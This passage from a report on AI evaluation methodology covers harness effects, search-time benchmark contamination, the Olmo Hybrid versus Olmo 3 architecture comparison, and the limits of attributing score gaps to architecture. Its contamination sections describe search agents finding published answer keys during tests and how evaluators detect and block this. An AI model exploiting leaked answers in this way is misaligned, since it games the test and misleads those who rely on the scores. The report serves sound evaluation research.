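The second harness also affects the score. Llama could fetch about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paging and output, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Its score of zero reflects that requirement more than poor decisions about errors or duplicates.

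Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, used a harness to compensate for a weaker model. Stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, working from a sample of questions with answers from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The sample was 5% of the size of the full test. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91% without changing its weights.

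Most of the gain came from ordinary code that replaced some of the model's reasoning, sent different kinds of question to different procedures and enforced the answer format. One test's questions were so regular that fixed rules could solve them. The 91% is a real result for the combined system, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning.

### What web search adds to a score

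Suppose a benchmark asks who first made a certain compound, and the only good source is a scanned thesis. An agent can find the answer if its search engine has indexed the thesis. If someone later posts the question and answer on a forum, the same agent can copy the answer unless the evaluator has blocked the forum. The benchmark score therefore also depends on the search index, the test date and the list of blocked sites.

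In two of the harnesses in the GAIA study, the search tool used the model developer's own search service where one was available. A gap between Gemini and Claude in these harnesses may therefore partly reflect differences between the search services. This does not affect comparisons between the two harnesses for a single model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, with and without web search on six sets of mostly medical questions. They also checked whether the pages it opened contained both the question and its answer. The figures are percentages:

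| Benchmark | Score without search | Score with search | Questions whose answer the agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 |

Search raised every score, but only part of the gain came from finding published answers. On MedXpertQA, the score rose by 12 points although the agent found the published answer to less than 1% of the questions. Most of that improvement probably came from using search as intended, to look up medical information.

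The test date also matters because a model trained on newer text may already know the answer to an old search question and use the web only to confirm it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study that tested eleven models and used the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for this. The study's benchmark, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), counters it with time-bound questions and a continually refreshed knowledge base.

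### Finding the answer key during a test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from Scale AI. They tested search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The study reports a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy on the affected questions fell after the team blocked Hugging Face.

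If blocking the site lowered accuracy by 20 points on 3% of questions, the overall score would fall by only 0.6 points, though that could still decide first place on a close leaderboard.

Blocking Hugging Face is also not enough. Wang and colleagues note that exam questions appear in forums, question banks and study sites, while a page that hosts a benchmark may contain no answers. They distinguish three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include addresses associated with a benchmark or an exam site. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question or its source text. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer. Their software matches addresses to find the first level and text to find the second, and a language model judges whether the answer is there. On Medbullets, this caught 83.3% of the cases that human reviewers identified.

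Wang and colleagues report that leakage raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 with no suspicious address in the search results. But the agent found the actual answer to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on questions without a suspicious address (92.8%) than it did overall (91.3%). Questions with and without a suspicious address probably differ in difficulty as well as in leakage.

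The effect of leakage is easier to estimate on MedMCQA because many of its answers leaked. The agent was right on about 96% of the questions whose answers it found and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, leakage added about 2.6 points to the agent's score of 87.3%.

These rates can depend heavily on the search tool. Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to 2.7% of MedQA's questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

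Anthropic has published corrections that show how much such cases affected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test with 1,266 questions. In March 2026, an improved detection method flagged three more "unintended solutions" in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent run, in which one copy of the model assigned research to others, the method flagged 11 cases. Anthropic extended its list of blocked sites and reran those questions. The model solved eight of them again, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

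Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score to about 85.9%. The rerun suggests that this would have been too low, since an agent that comes across a leaked answer may also be able to find it legitimately. But the rerun gave the model a second attempt, so the resulting score may be slightly too high.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks known sites and has another Claude model read every transcript for signs of leaked answers. Staff check the flagged cases and mark confirmed ones wrong. In February, an improved version of this process found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. That change reflects only what the earlier checks had missed, so it does not show what the model would have scored with no blocked sites and no review. Epoch AI points out that evaluators have to keep updating their blocklists because copies of the questions can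 appear anywhere on the web.

### One standard harness or the best one for each model

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, to compare models, and using leading products, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best agents can do.

A standard harness removes one difference between the tests, but it can still suit some models better than others, so the resulting ranking is specific to that harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case from the software company LangChain in which a harness tuned for one model produced a lower score with another. In their own experiment, GPT-5.4 ranked first with the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 with the improved one and GLM-5.1 with the full one.

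Letting harnesses differ without reporting them is worse, because the difference can reverse a ranking. Kimi K2.6 in the full harness scores 8 points higher than GLM-5.1 in the minimal one, but GLM-5.1 scores 5 points higher when both use the full harness.

Testing each model with its best harness measures what a developer can get out of it with effort, but evaluators may not put equal effort into every model. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and did less tuning for the rest, according to Starace. Tuning can also fit the harness to the benchmark. Anthropic turned off thinking for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp because the model scored higher that way, and the multi-agent version added almost 3 points more. Reporting the best result from many versions also inflates the score by chance, which an evaluator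 can avoid by choosing the harness on separate questions.

A company buying a coding agent needs scores for the finished products, each tested in its own harness. A company replacing the model in its existing harness should test the candidates there, because standard scores and product scores may not carry over. For researchers who want to know whether one model is better in general, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, settings and stopping rules. If the models' ranking changes between harnesses, there may be no general answer about which is better.

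## Changing only the architecture: Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

Ai2 came close to changing only the architecture when it trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model released in March 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) reports that the model reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 7B with 49% fewer training tokens. But the two models' training was not identical, so Ai2's smaller, more tightly controlled experiments give better evidence about the cause of the gain.

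### Attention and recurrent layers

Olmo 3 is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its layers use attention to draw on earlier text. Suppose a story says that Ann hid a letter in the blue box, and a page later the model has to continue "She took the letter out of the". An attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. Tokens whose keys match the query well get large weights, and the layer outputs a weighted average of the information stored with each token. If "blue" gets a weight of 0.9, the output is mostly information about "blue".

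A full attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. At 32,000 tokens, one such layer of Olmo 3's size needs 512 MiB. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size state and updates it after each token. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes this state as "a summary of all information that came before". In Olmo Hybrid, the state takes about 1 MiB per layer, however long the text is.

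Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet. The state is a table of numbers, S, and each token changes it as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The key k works like an address in the table, and v is the new content to store there. The number α controls how much of the old table is kept, and β controls how strongly the update changes what is at the address. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by a query.

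The 2 in the formula, which the original Gated DeltaNet lacks, lets the layer swap two stored items. Suppose the table holds 3 and 5, nothing fades (α = 1), there is no new content, and k points along the difference between the two addresses. As β approaches 1, the updated table approaches (5, 3). Without the 2, the strongest possible update gives (4, 4), which no longer shows which number was where.

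Code such as `a, b = b, a` swaps the values of two variables. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of such swaps. A recurrent layer can, but its fixed-size state cannot hold an arbitrarily long list for later lookup. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve a problem that requires both, in which it must follow swaps to find a position in a list and then read the item there.

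They also trained small models on this problem. With 128 swaps and a list of 128 zeros and ones, the transformer was right 54% of the time, a purely recurrent model 64%, and the hybrid 100%. A hybrid without the 2 scored 57%, barely better than guessing.

### What Ai2 changed and what it kept the same

In Olmo 3 7B, three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens, and the rest can attend to the whole text. For Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 replaced the sliding-window layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers, so three recurrent layers come before each attention layer.

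Even this replacement changes the network's layout, its number of weights, or both. A Gated DeltaNet layer has more weights than the attention layer it replaces, so a hybrid with Olmo 3's exact layout would have had 7.7 billion weights instead of 6.8 billion and would have trained more slowly. Ai2 made the network slightly narrower, which brought it to 7.0 billion weights and roughly the same training speed as Olmo 3.

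The two kinds of experiment made different choices:

| Factor | Smaller experiments | Full 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same mix | Olmo Hybrid used the improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | Same | Different, though similar for most of training |
| Layout | Same number of layers and heads, same width | Olmo Hybrid slightly narrower, with 30 heads instead of 32 |
| Number of weights | Not matched | 7.0 billion and 6.8 billion |

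### The smaller experiments

Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids at seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They measured each model's loss after five amounts of training, from about 10 to 160 tokens per weight. Loss here is the average prediction error per token on text not used in training.

For each architecture, they then fitted a curve to the 35 results:

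L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A scales the loss from having too few weights, and B scales the loss from having too little data. The fit uses each model's actual number of weights, which partly corrects for the models' unequal sizes.

Within the range tested, the hybrid was clearly better. At 10²⁰ training operations, the fitted loss was 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.04 to 0.10.

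To find the source of the advantage, the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for all architectures. B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals did not overlap. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8.

But E also differed in this fit, at 1.597 for the hybrid and 1.569 for the transformer. With 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, the printed coefficients give both architectures a loss of about 2.21, so the hybrid's predicted advantage disappears. The fit with free exponents predicted the full models better, giving 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.16 for Olmo 3, compared with measured losses of 2.14 and 2.17. But its coefficients are too uncertain to show where the advantage comes from.

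Projections beyond the tested sizes are uncertain too. For a 7B model, Merrill and colleagues estimate that the transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach a loss of 2.474. The 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 3.47, so the hybrid could need more data than the transformer.

The team also tried other designs. These are average results at a nominal 1 billion weights, in bits per byte (lower is better):

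| Architecture | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 3:1 | 0.669 |
| Same hybrid without the 2 in the update | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2, another recurrent design, 3:1 | 0.698 |

Mixing in recurrent layers does not always help, since the Mamba2 hybrid did worse than the transformer at this size. The fourth row is a problem for the theory, because the hybrid without the 2 failed the swap test but did just as well on ordinary benchmarks. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other benefit of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gain. They trained each design only once at each size, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

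### The full model

Merrill and colleagues describe Olmo Hybrid as "largely comparable" to Olmo 3 7B. The 49% token saving comes from comparing these two full training runs, although Ai2 (2026) attributes it in a newsletter to "controlled pretraining studies". On ordinary web text, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B's loss with 35% fewer tokens. On six other benchmarks, the saving ranged from 19% to 58%.

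The better data mix could account for part of these savings. In preliminary runs with the older mix, the researchers saw similar trends early in training, which suggests that the new data does not explain all of them. They do not report how large the savings would have been by the end of training. Finding out would require training Olmo 3 7B on the new mix or Olmo Hybrid on the old one.

The table shows how many points Olmo Hybrid gained or lost relative to Olmo 3 at each stage of base training:

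| After | Maths | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | +3.7 | −2.5 | +3.4 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Midtraining | +1.4 | +0.8 | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Long-document training | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The multiple-choice gains are the most consistent. The changes in scores on code and open-ended questions are harder to interpret because the midtraining also differed. Ai2 gave Olmo Hybrid more strictly filtered data, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs.

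The long-document results show how a second change can make the effect of architecture look larger than it is. On RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. But Ai2 extended the two models to long texts with different methods, DroPE for the hybrid and YaRN for Olmo 3. With YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9%, which narrows the gap from 14.1 points to 6.0. Ai2 reports no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, which might also have raised its score.

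### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both 7B models the same texts and compared the probabilities they assigned to each next token. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token, though its advantage varied. On average, it assigned about 3.9% higher probability than the transformer did to content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% higher probability to function words, such as "the" and "of".

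The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. Both models have attention layers, which can look up the earlier copy. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. In tests with artificial text, the transformer was better at predicting the closing bracket at every distance tested, while the hybrid was better at recalling which person or object had a certain property.

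Li and Merrill describe the two models as closely matched in data mix, but the 7B models differ in data as described above. Better data might also help most with content words, which depend more on knowledge of the world. Their comparison of three models with 1 billion weights avoids this problem because the data were matched. The largest gap in loss between the transformer and the hybrid was about 0.06 over all tokens, but about 0.12 on content words that did not complete a repeated phrase. The purely recurrent model also beat the transformer on those words, but its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of both models with attention when continuing repeated phrases.

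A single average can therefore hide opposite strengths. Later in training, the transformer and the purely recurrent model had nearly the same overall loss, although one was better at copying and the other at predicting new content.

### After post-training

Ai2 then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid. These are Olmo Hybrid's gains or losses relative to Olmo 3, in points:

| Stage | MMLU | BBH | MATH | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 3 |
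|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think after SFT | +5.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +5.1 |
| Instruct after SFT | +4.8 | −3.7 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Instruct after DPO | +4.5 | −12.0 | −6.7 | −10.2 | +13.0 |

After DPO, the hybrid kept its gain in knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Its small lead on BBH as a base model became a 12-point deficit, and its AIME score was half that of Olmo 3 (10.2% compared with 20.4%). The hybrid did much better than Olmo 3 on AlpacaEval, which tests chat replies.

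This does not show that hybrids are worse at reasoning, because Ai2 had developed the post-training recipe for transformers. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data would help. A shared recipe, like a standard harness, can suit one model better than the other. The recipes were also not identical, since Ai2 added examples of tool use to the hybrid's Think training.

### Added reasoning compared with architecture

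*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) tested the Instruct and Think versions of both models on five kinds of artificial problem. When the problems were easy, most of the difference in scores came from reasoning. For example, when the models had to follow a few swaps and look up a planet in a table, both Think models scored 95% to 97%, while both Instruct models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

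On harder versions, the architectures also diverged, but in opposite directions on two of the tasks. In one, particles exchange velocities in a series of collisions, so the model has to keep track of a long chain of updates. In the other, the model calculates new variables from earlier ones and has to look up many values. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, or 32 starting variables and 32 layers of calculation, the scores were:

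| Task | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo Hybrid Think |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 49% | 94% |
| Arithmetic | 56% | 30% |

The Instruct models scored between 27% and 40% on collisions across all difficulties and about 25% on the hardest arithmetic problems. Adding reasoning therefore helped in a wider range of cases than changing the architecture did, but on a hard problem the two Think models could differ by just as much.

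Neither effect is cleanly isolated. The Think models could write up to 4,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 256, so the measured benefit of reasoning includes the effect of a much larger token limit. On some of the hardest problems, Think models ran out of tokens before they answered. The Think models also seem to have had different amounts of post-training. The hybrid's name includes "SFT", and Merrill and colleagues describe only that stage for it, while Olmo 3 Think also went through DPO and reinforcement learning. However, Rawat and colleagues list the same three stages for all the models.

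### When the serving software affects one architecture more

A fair comparison also needs suitable hosting software. Merrill and colleagues had to turn off two speed features in vLLM to get the best results from the post-trained hybrid, whose scores dropped sharply with them on. One feature compiles the network's calculations into faster code, which can slightly change how numbers are rounded. They suspect that these small errors build up in the hybrid because each recurrent update starts from the previous state. Storing the state with more digits while leaving compilation on gave scores similar to those with the features off.

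Someone who tested both models with vLLM's usual settings could therefore have mistaken a software problem for a weakness of the hybrid architecture. Using the same settings for both models would not have prevented this, because those settings affected the two models differently.

The same weights can also score very differently on different software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study in which one model's GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five serving programs. If an evaluator tests two models on different versions of vLLM, the version could explain part of the gap. Rerunning both on the same version removes that explanation, but Verma points out that the rerun shows only that the two models differ in use. Attributing the difference to one part of the architecture requires a matched experiment that changes only that part.

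### Whether the gain carries over to other models

Architectural improvements have often failed to carry over to new settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many published changes to the transformer in a shared setup and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the changes that did help were minor or had been developed in the same codebase used for the test.

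Ai2's results could have the same limitation. Ai2 chose the 3:1 hybrid after comparing several designs in its own software, and its full-scale test covers only one pair of models. The hybrid's gain is unlikely to be luck, because it also appeared at seven small sizes, but other laboratories would have to repeat the comparison with their own data and code to show that the gain holds more widely.

*Priming* (2026) converts finished transformers, Qwen3 8B and 32B, into hybrids, which takes less compute than training both architectures from scratch. The researchers also give the original transformers the same reasoning fine-tuning, so this extra training cannot explain a difference between the two. But the hybrids start from weights trained for a transformer, so the comparison tests the conversion of an existing model, and a hybrid trained from scratch could behave differently.

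Comparing finished models from different laboratories is much less informative. In Merrill and colleagues' tests of base models, four hybrids with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, had average maths scores from 32.1% to 65.7%. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which have different architectures but nearly the same training, scored 54.6% and 55.1%.

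## Why a score gap between two hosted systems cannot be assigned to architecture

Two hosted systems from different companies differ in far more ways than Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid do. When one scores higher than the other, architecture is only one of several possible reasons. The eight cases show how far a score can move when different parts change:

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | How far the score moved |
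|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base and Think after SFT | Post-training and the test method | Architecture | MATH: 39.8% to 94.4% |
| gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | Prompt and temperature | Weights, reasoning effort, questions | 74% to 80%, within chance |
| GLM-5.3 at different hosts | Hosting, mainly the cap on reply length | Published weights, questions | HLE-250: 63.6% to 7.6% with a 16,384-token cap |
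| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards | Weights | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 88.0% to 84.3% |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Weights, possibly other parts | Name, prompts, temperature | Primes and composites: 84.0% to 51.1% |
| Seven chat systems and their APIs | Hidden instructions, settings, possibly more | Public model name, questions, time of the test | 3.4 points on average, 28.4 at most |
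| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses | Harness | Model, tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks: 68% to 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid after pretraining | Architecture and part of the data mix | Most of the training method | −2.5 to +3.7 points across five groups of tests |

As far as outsiders can tell, the architecture stayed the same in the first seven rows, but the score changed by up to 56 points. Even a change of 4 or 5 points can reorder a close leaderboard.

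The table does not show that architecture matters less than hosting or post-training. Its rows use different benchmarks, and several report extreme results. For example, 79 of the 103 endpoints that Artificial Analysis tested were not measurably worse than the reference. Ai2 compared two good designs of nearly the same size, and a network with a hundredth of the weights would probably score far lower than either.

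### One gap and several unknowns

Suppose system X scores 82% on a benchmark and system Y, from another company, scores 74%. The evaluator used the same questions, prompts and token limits for both, and ran enough tests to rule out chance. The two systems still differ in architecture, training data, training compute (the number of calculations used in training), post-training and serving, which covers hidden instructions, safeguards, routing and hosting. In the simplest case, the effects of these differences add up to the gap:

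architecture + data + compute + post-training + serving = 8 points

This is one equation with five unknowns, so infinitely many combinations satisfy it. Here are two invented ones, in points:

| Difference between X and Y | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | +8 | −3 |
| Training data | 0 | +4 |
| Training compute | 0 | +2 |
| Post-training | 0 | +6 |
| Serving | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +8 | +8 |

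Suppose system X scores 82% on a benchmark and system Y scores 74%. One explanation is that X leads entirely because of its architecture. Another is that X's architecture lowers its score by 3 points relative to Y, while better data and post-training raise it by 11. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, so the scores are no evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought the second explanation was three times as likely as the first before the test should still think so afterwards.

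Partial knowledge of the other effects may not help much. If an outsider knew that the other four effects add up to somewhere between −5 and +15 points, architecture's contribution to the 8-point gap would lie between −7 and +13. To show that X's architecture helped at all, the outsider would have to rule out that the other effects add up to 8 points or more. This is difficult when post-training or hosting alone can move a score by 50 points.

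Some published figures show how easily a gap could mislead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well each model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A Chinese technology outlet, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets these losses and OpenAI's beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

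| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Someone who saw only the index scores could easily have concluded that o3 had the better network.

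Pretraining losses cannot be used to separate the causes of a score gap between two companies' models, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The index scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, and some of that 3-point gap may come from the difference in configuration.

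A score gap could also come from tools that a provider hasn't disclosed. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which a language model connected to a calculator did better at arithmetic than the model alone. If company X had connected a calculator behind its API without announcing it, the calculator could account for X's whole lead on an arithmetic benchmark.

### When architecture has no single effect

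The equation assumes that an architecture adds the same number of points whatever surrounds it. Suppose a laboratory could test two architectures, A and B, in two harnesses while keeping everything else equal:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 70% | 73% |
| Architecture B | 64% | 74% |
| A's lead | +6 points | −1 point |

The laboratory knows all four scores, but A's contribution still has no single value because it depends on how the harnesses are weighted. A's average lead is 2.5 points if both harnesses count equally, 4.6 points if harness 1 gets 80% of the weight, and 0.4 points if it gets 20%.

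Now suppose one company sells A in harness 2, which scores 73%, and another sells B in harness 1, which scores 64%. An analyst could try to explain the 9-point gap by starting with the lower-scoring product and changing one part at a time. Changing the architecture first adds 6 points, and changing the harness then adds 3. Changing the harness first adds 10 points, and changing the architecture then subtracts 1. Both calculations are correct, so whether the architecture's effect is positive or negative depends on the order of the changes.

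Averaging the two attributes 2.5 points to the architecture and 6.5 to the harness. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. It is a reasonable convention for dividing the gap, but a customer who uses harness 2 would still get a score one point lower by choosing A.

The average also requires scores that outsiders do not have. If each of the five parts in the earlier equation could come from either company, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible systems. Calculating the average would take all 32 scores, but the companies sell only two of them.

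Such reversals have occurred in Ai2's models. Olmo Hybrid had a small lead on BBH but fell behind after DPO. Its Think version did far better than Olmo 3's on hard collision problems but much worse on hard arithmetic. The effect of its architecture therefore seems to depend on both the post-training and the task.

### Adding more benchmarks

Testing X and Y on 20 benchmarks gives 20 score gaps. If each of the five differences has its own effect on each benchmark, there are 100 unknowns and only 20 gaps to solve for them. If the effects are the same on every benchmark, each gap is an estimate of the same total, so the extra tests only make the estimate of that total more precise.

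Running more benchmarks does not help, because each system has the same architecture, data and post-training in every test. To separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data, an evaluator would need a system with X's architecture and Y's data, and none of the tests includes one.

Benchmark results also overlap heavily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data as its own, which covers 38 benchmarks. Two factors explained most of the variation in scores. One was general capability. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths. A long list of benchmark scores may therefore contain little more information than two numbers.

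A pattern of gaps across tasks can still be a clue to architecture. In theory, certain recurrent layers help a network follow a long series of swaps. If X led only on tasks of that kind, this would be some evidence that X has such layers and that they help. But X would show the same pattern if its developer had trained it on many similar tasks.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and less on tasks with images. They do not try to determine whether the difference comes from architecture, data or post-training.

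### Regressions across many models

A regression uses many models instead of two. The analyst lists each model's architecture, data, compute and post-training next to its score, then estimates how the score changes with each factor. This works only if the analyst knows these factors and they vary independently of one another.

Ho and colleagues' study is a good example of what this approach can estimate. They first put 179 models on one capability scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 benchmark scores:

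score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and 88% when C is one unit higher than D and α is 2. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

The researchers then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

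C = k ln F + b

The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b covers everything else. Estimating k required models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

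This figure is very uncertain. The central estimate was 4 or 5 using the k from either of the two older families, and about 20 using the k from LLaMA 3.1. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50.

The term b also combines architecture with data, post-training and every other way of getting more capability from the same compute. Many of the benchmark results came from outside sources that do not use the same harness for every model, so b can include differences in testing too. Even separating compute from everything else is difficult, because developers have tended to increase compute and introduce new methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues relied on the LLaMA families to address this problem. Separating architecture from data would require model families in which only the architecture changes.

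### Missing and misleading inputs

Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The article reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations.

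In Ho and colleagues' formula, overestimating a model's compute by a factor of three makes the estimate of b too low by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18. That is equivalent to about seven months of progress at the estimated rate, and is larger than the 0.14 difference in capability between GPT-5 and o3 at high effort.

McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of the models, which is not enough to determine a figure for each. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov used the statement to revise an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, halving the estimated amount of training hardware and lowering the number of weights active for each token from about 650 billion to 450 billion. These are one person's guesses, but they show that estimates of architecture often depend on assumptions about compute, so an analyst who entered estimates of both into a regression would not have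 two independent measurements.

Compute figures can also leave out part of the training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*. Developers now use large amounts of compute for reasoning post-training, synthetic data generation and distillation. Regulatory definitions often miss this compute, so two models with the same official total may have been trained with very different amounts.

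Even full disclosure might not show whether architecture caused a score gap. Suppose company P has trained 50 models with architecture A on its own data, and company Q has trained 50 with architecture B on its own data. The hundred models contain only two combinations of architecture and data, so a regression cannot separate the two effects. A model with architecture A trained on Q's data would provide the missing comparison, but competitors rarely share their training data.

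A relationship that holds in one period may also change in the next. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much. A regression fitted to older models would probably have overestimated how much capability improved with the lower loss.

Better statistical methods cannot replace the missing inputs. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched its Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' approach, to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the benefits as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. These help show whether one model is more capable than another, but not why.

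### Working out an architecture through an API

A serious objection to this argument is that outsiders can sometimes discover parts of a closed model's architecture. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured response times and found evidence that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts text into lists of numbers, is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. OpenAI had not disclosed this.

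Some companies save the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. If the endings differ, the saved results can be reused only when the calculations for the beginning do not depend on what comes later, as in a decoder-only transformer. OpenAI's endpoint responded faster to prompts that shared their first 95% with an earlier prompt, which suggests it was reusing such results. But nearly all chat models are decoder-only, so we can learn little from this test about how their architectures differ.

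Output probabilities can reveal a network's width, the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. To produce the next token, the network uses the final list to calculate a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, while the list is much shorter.

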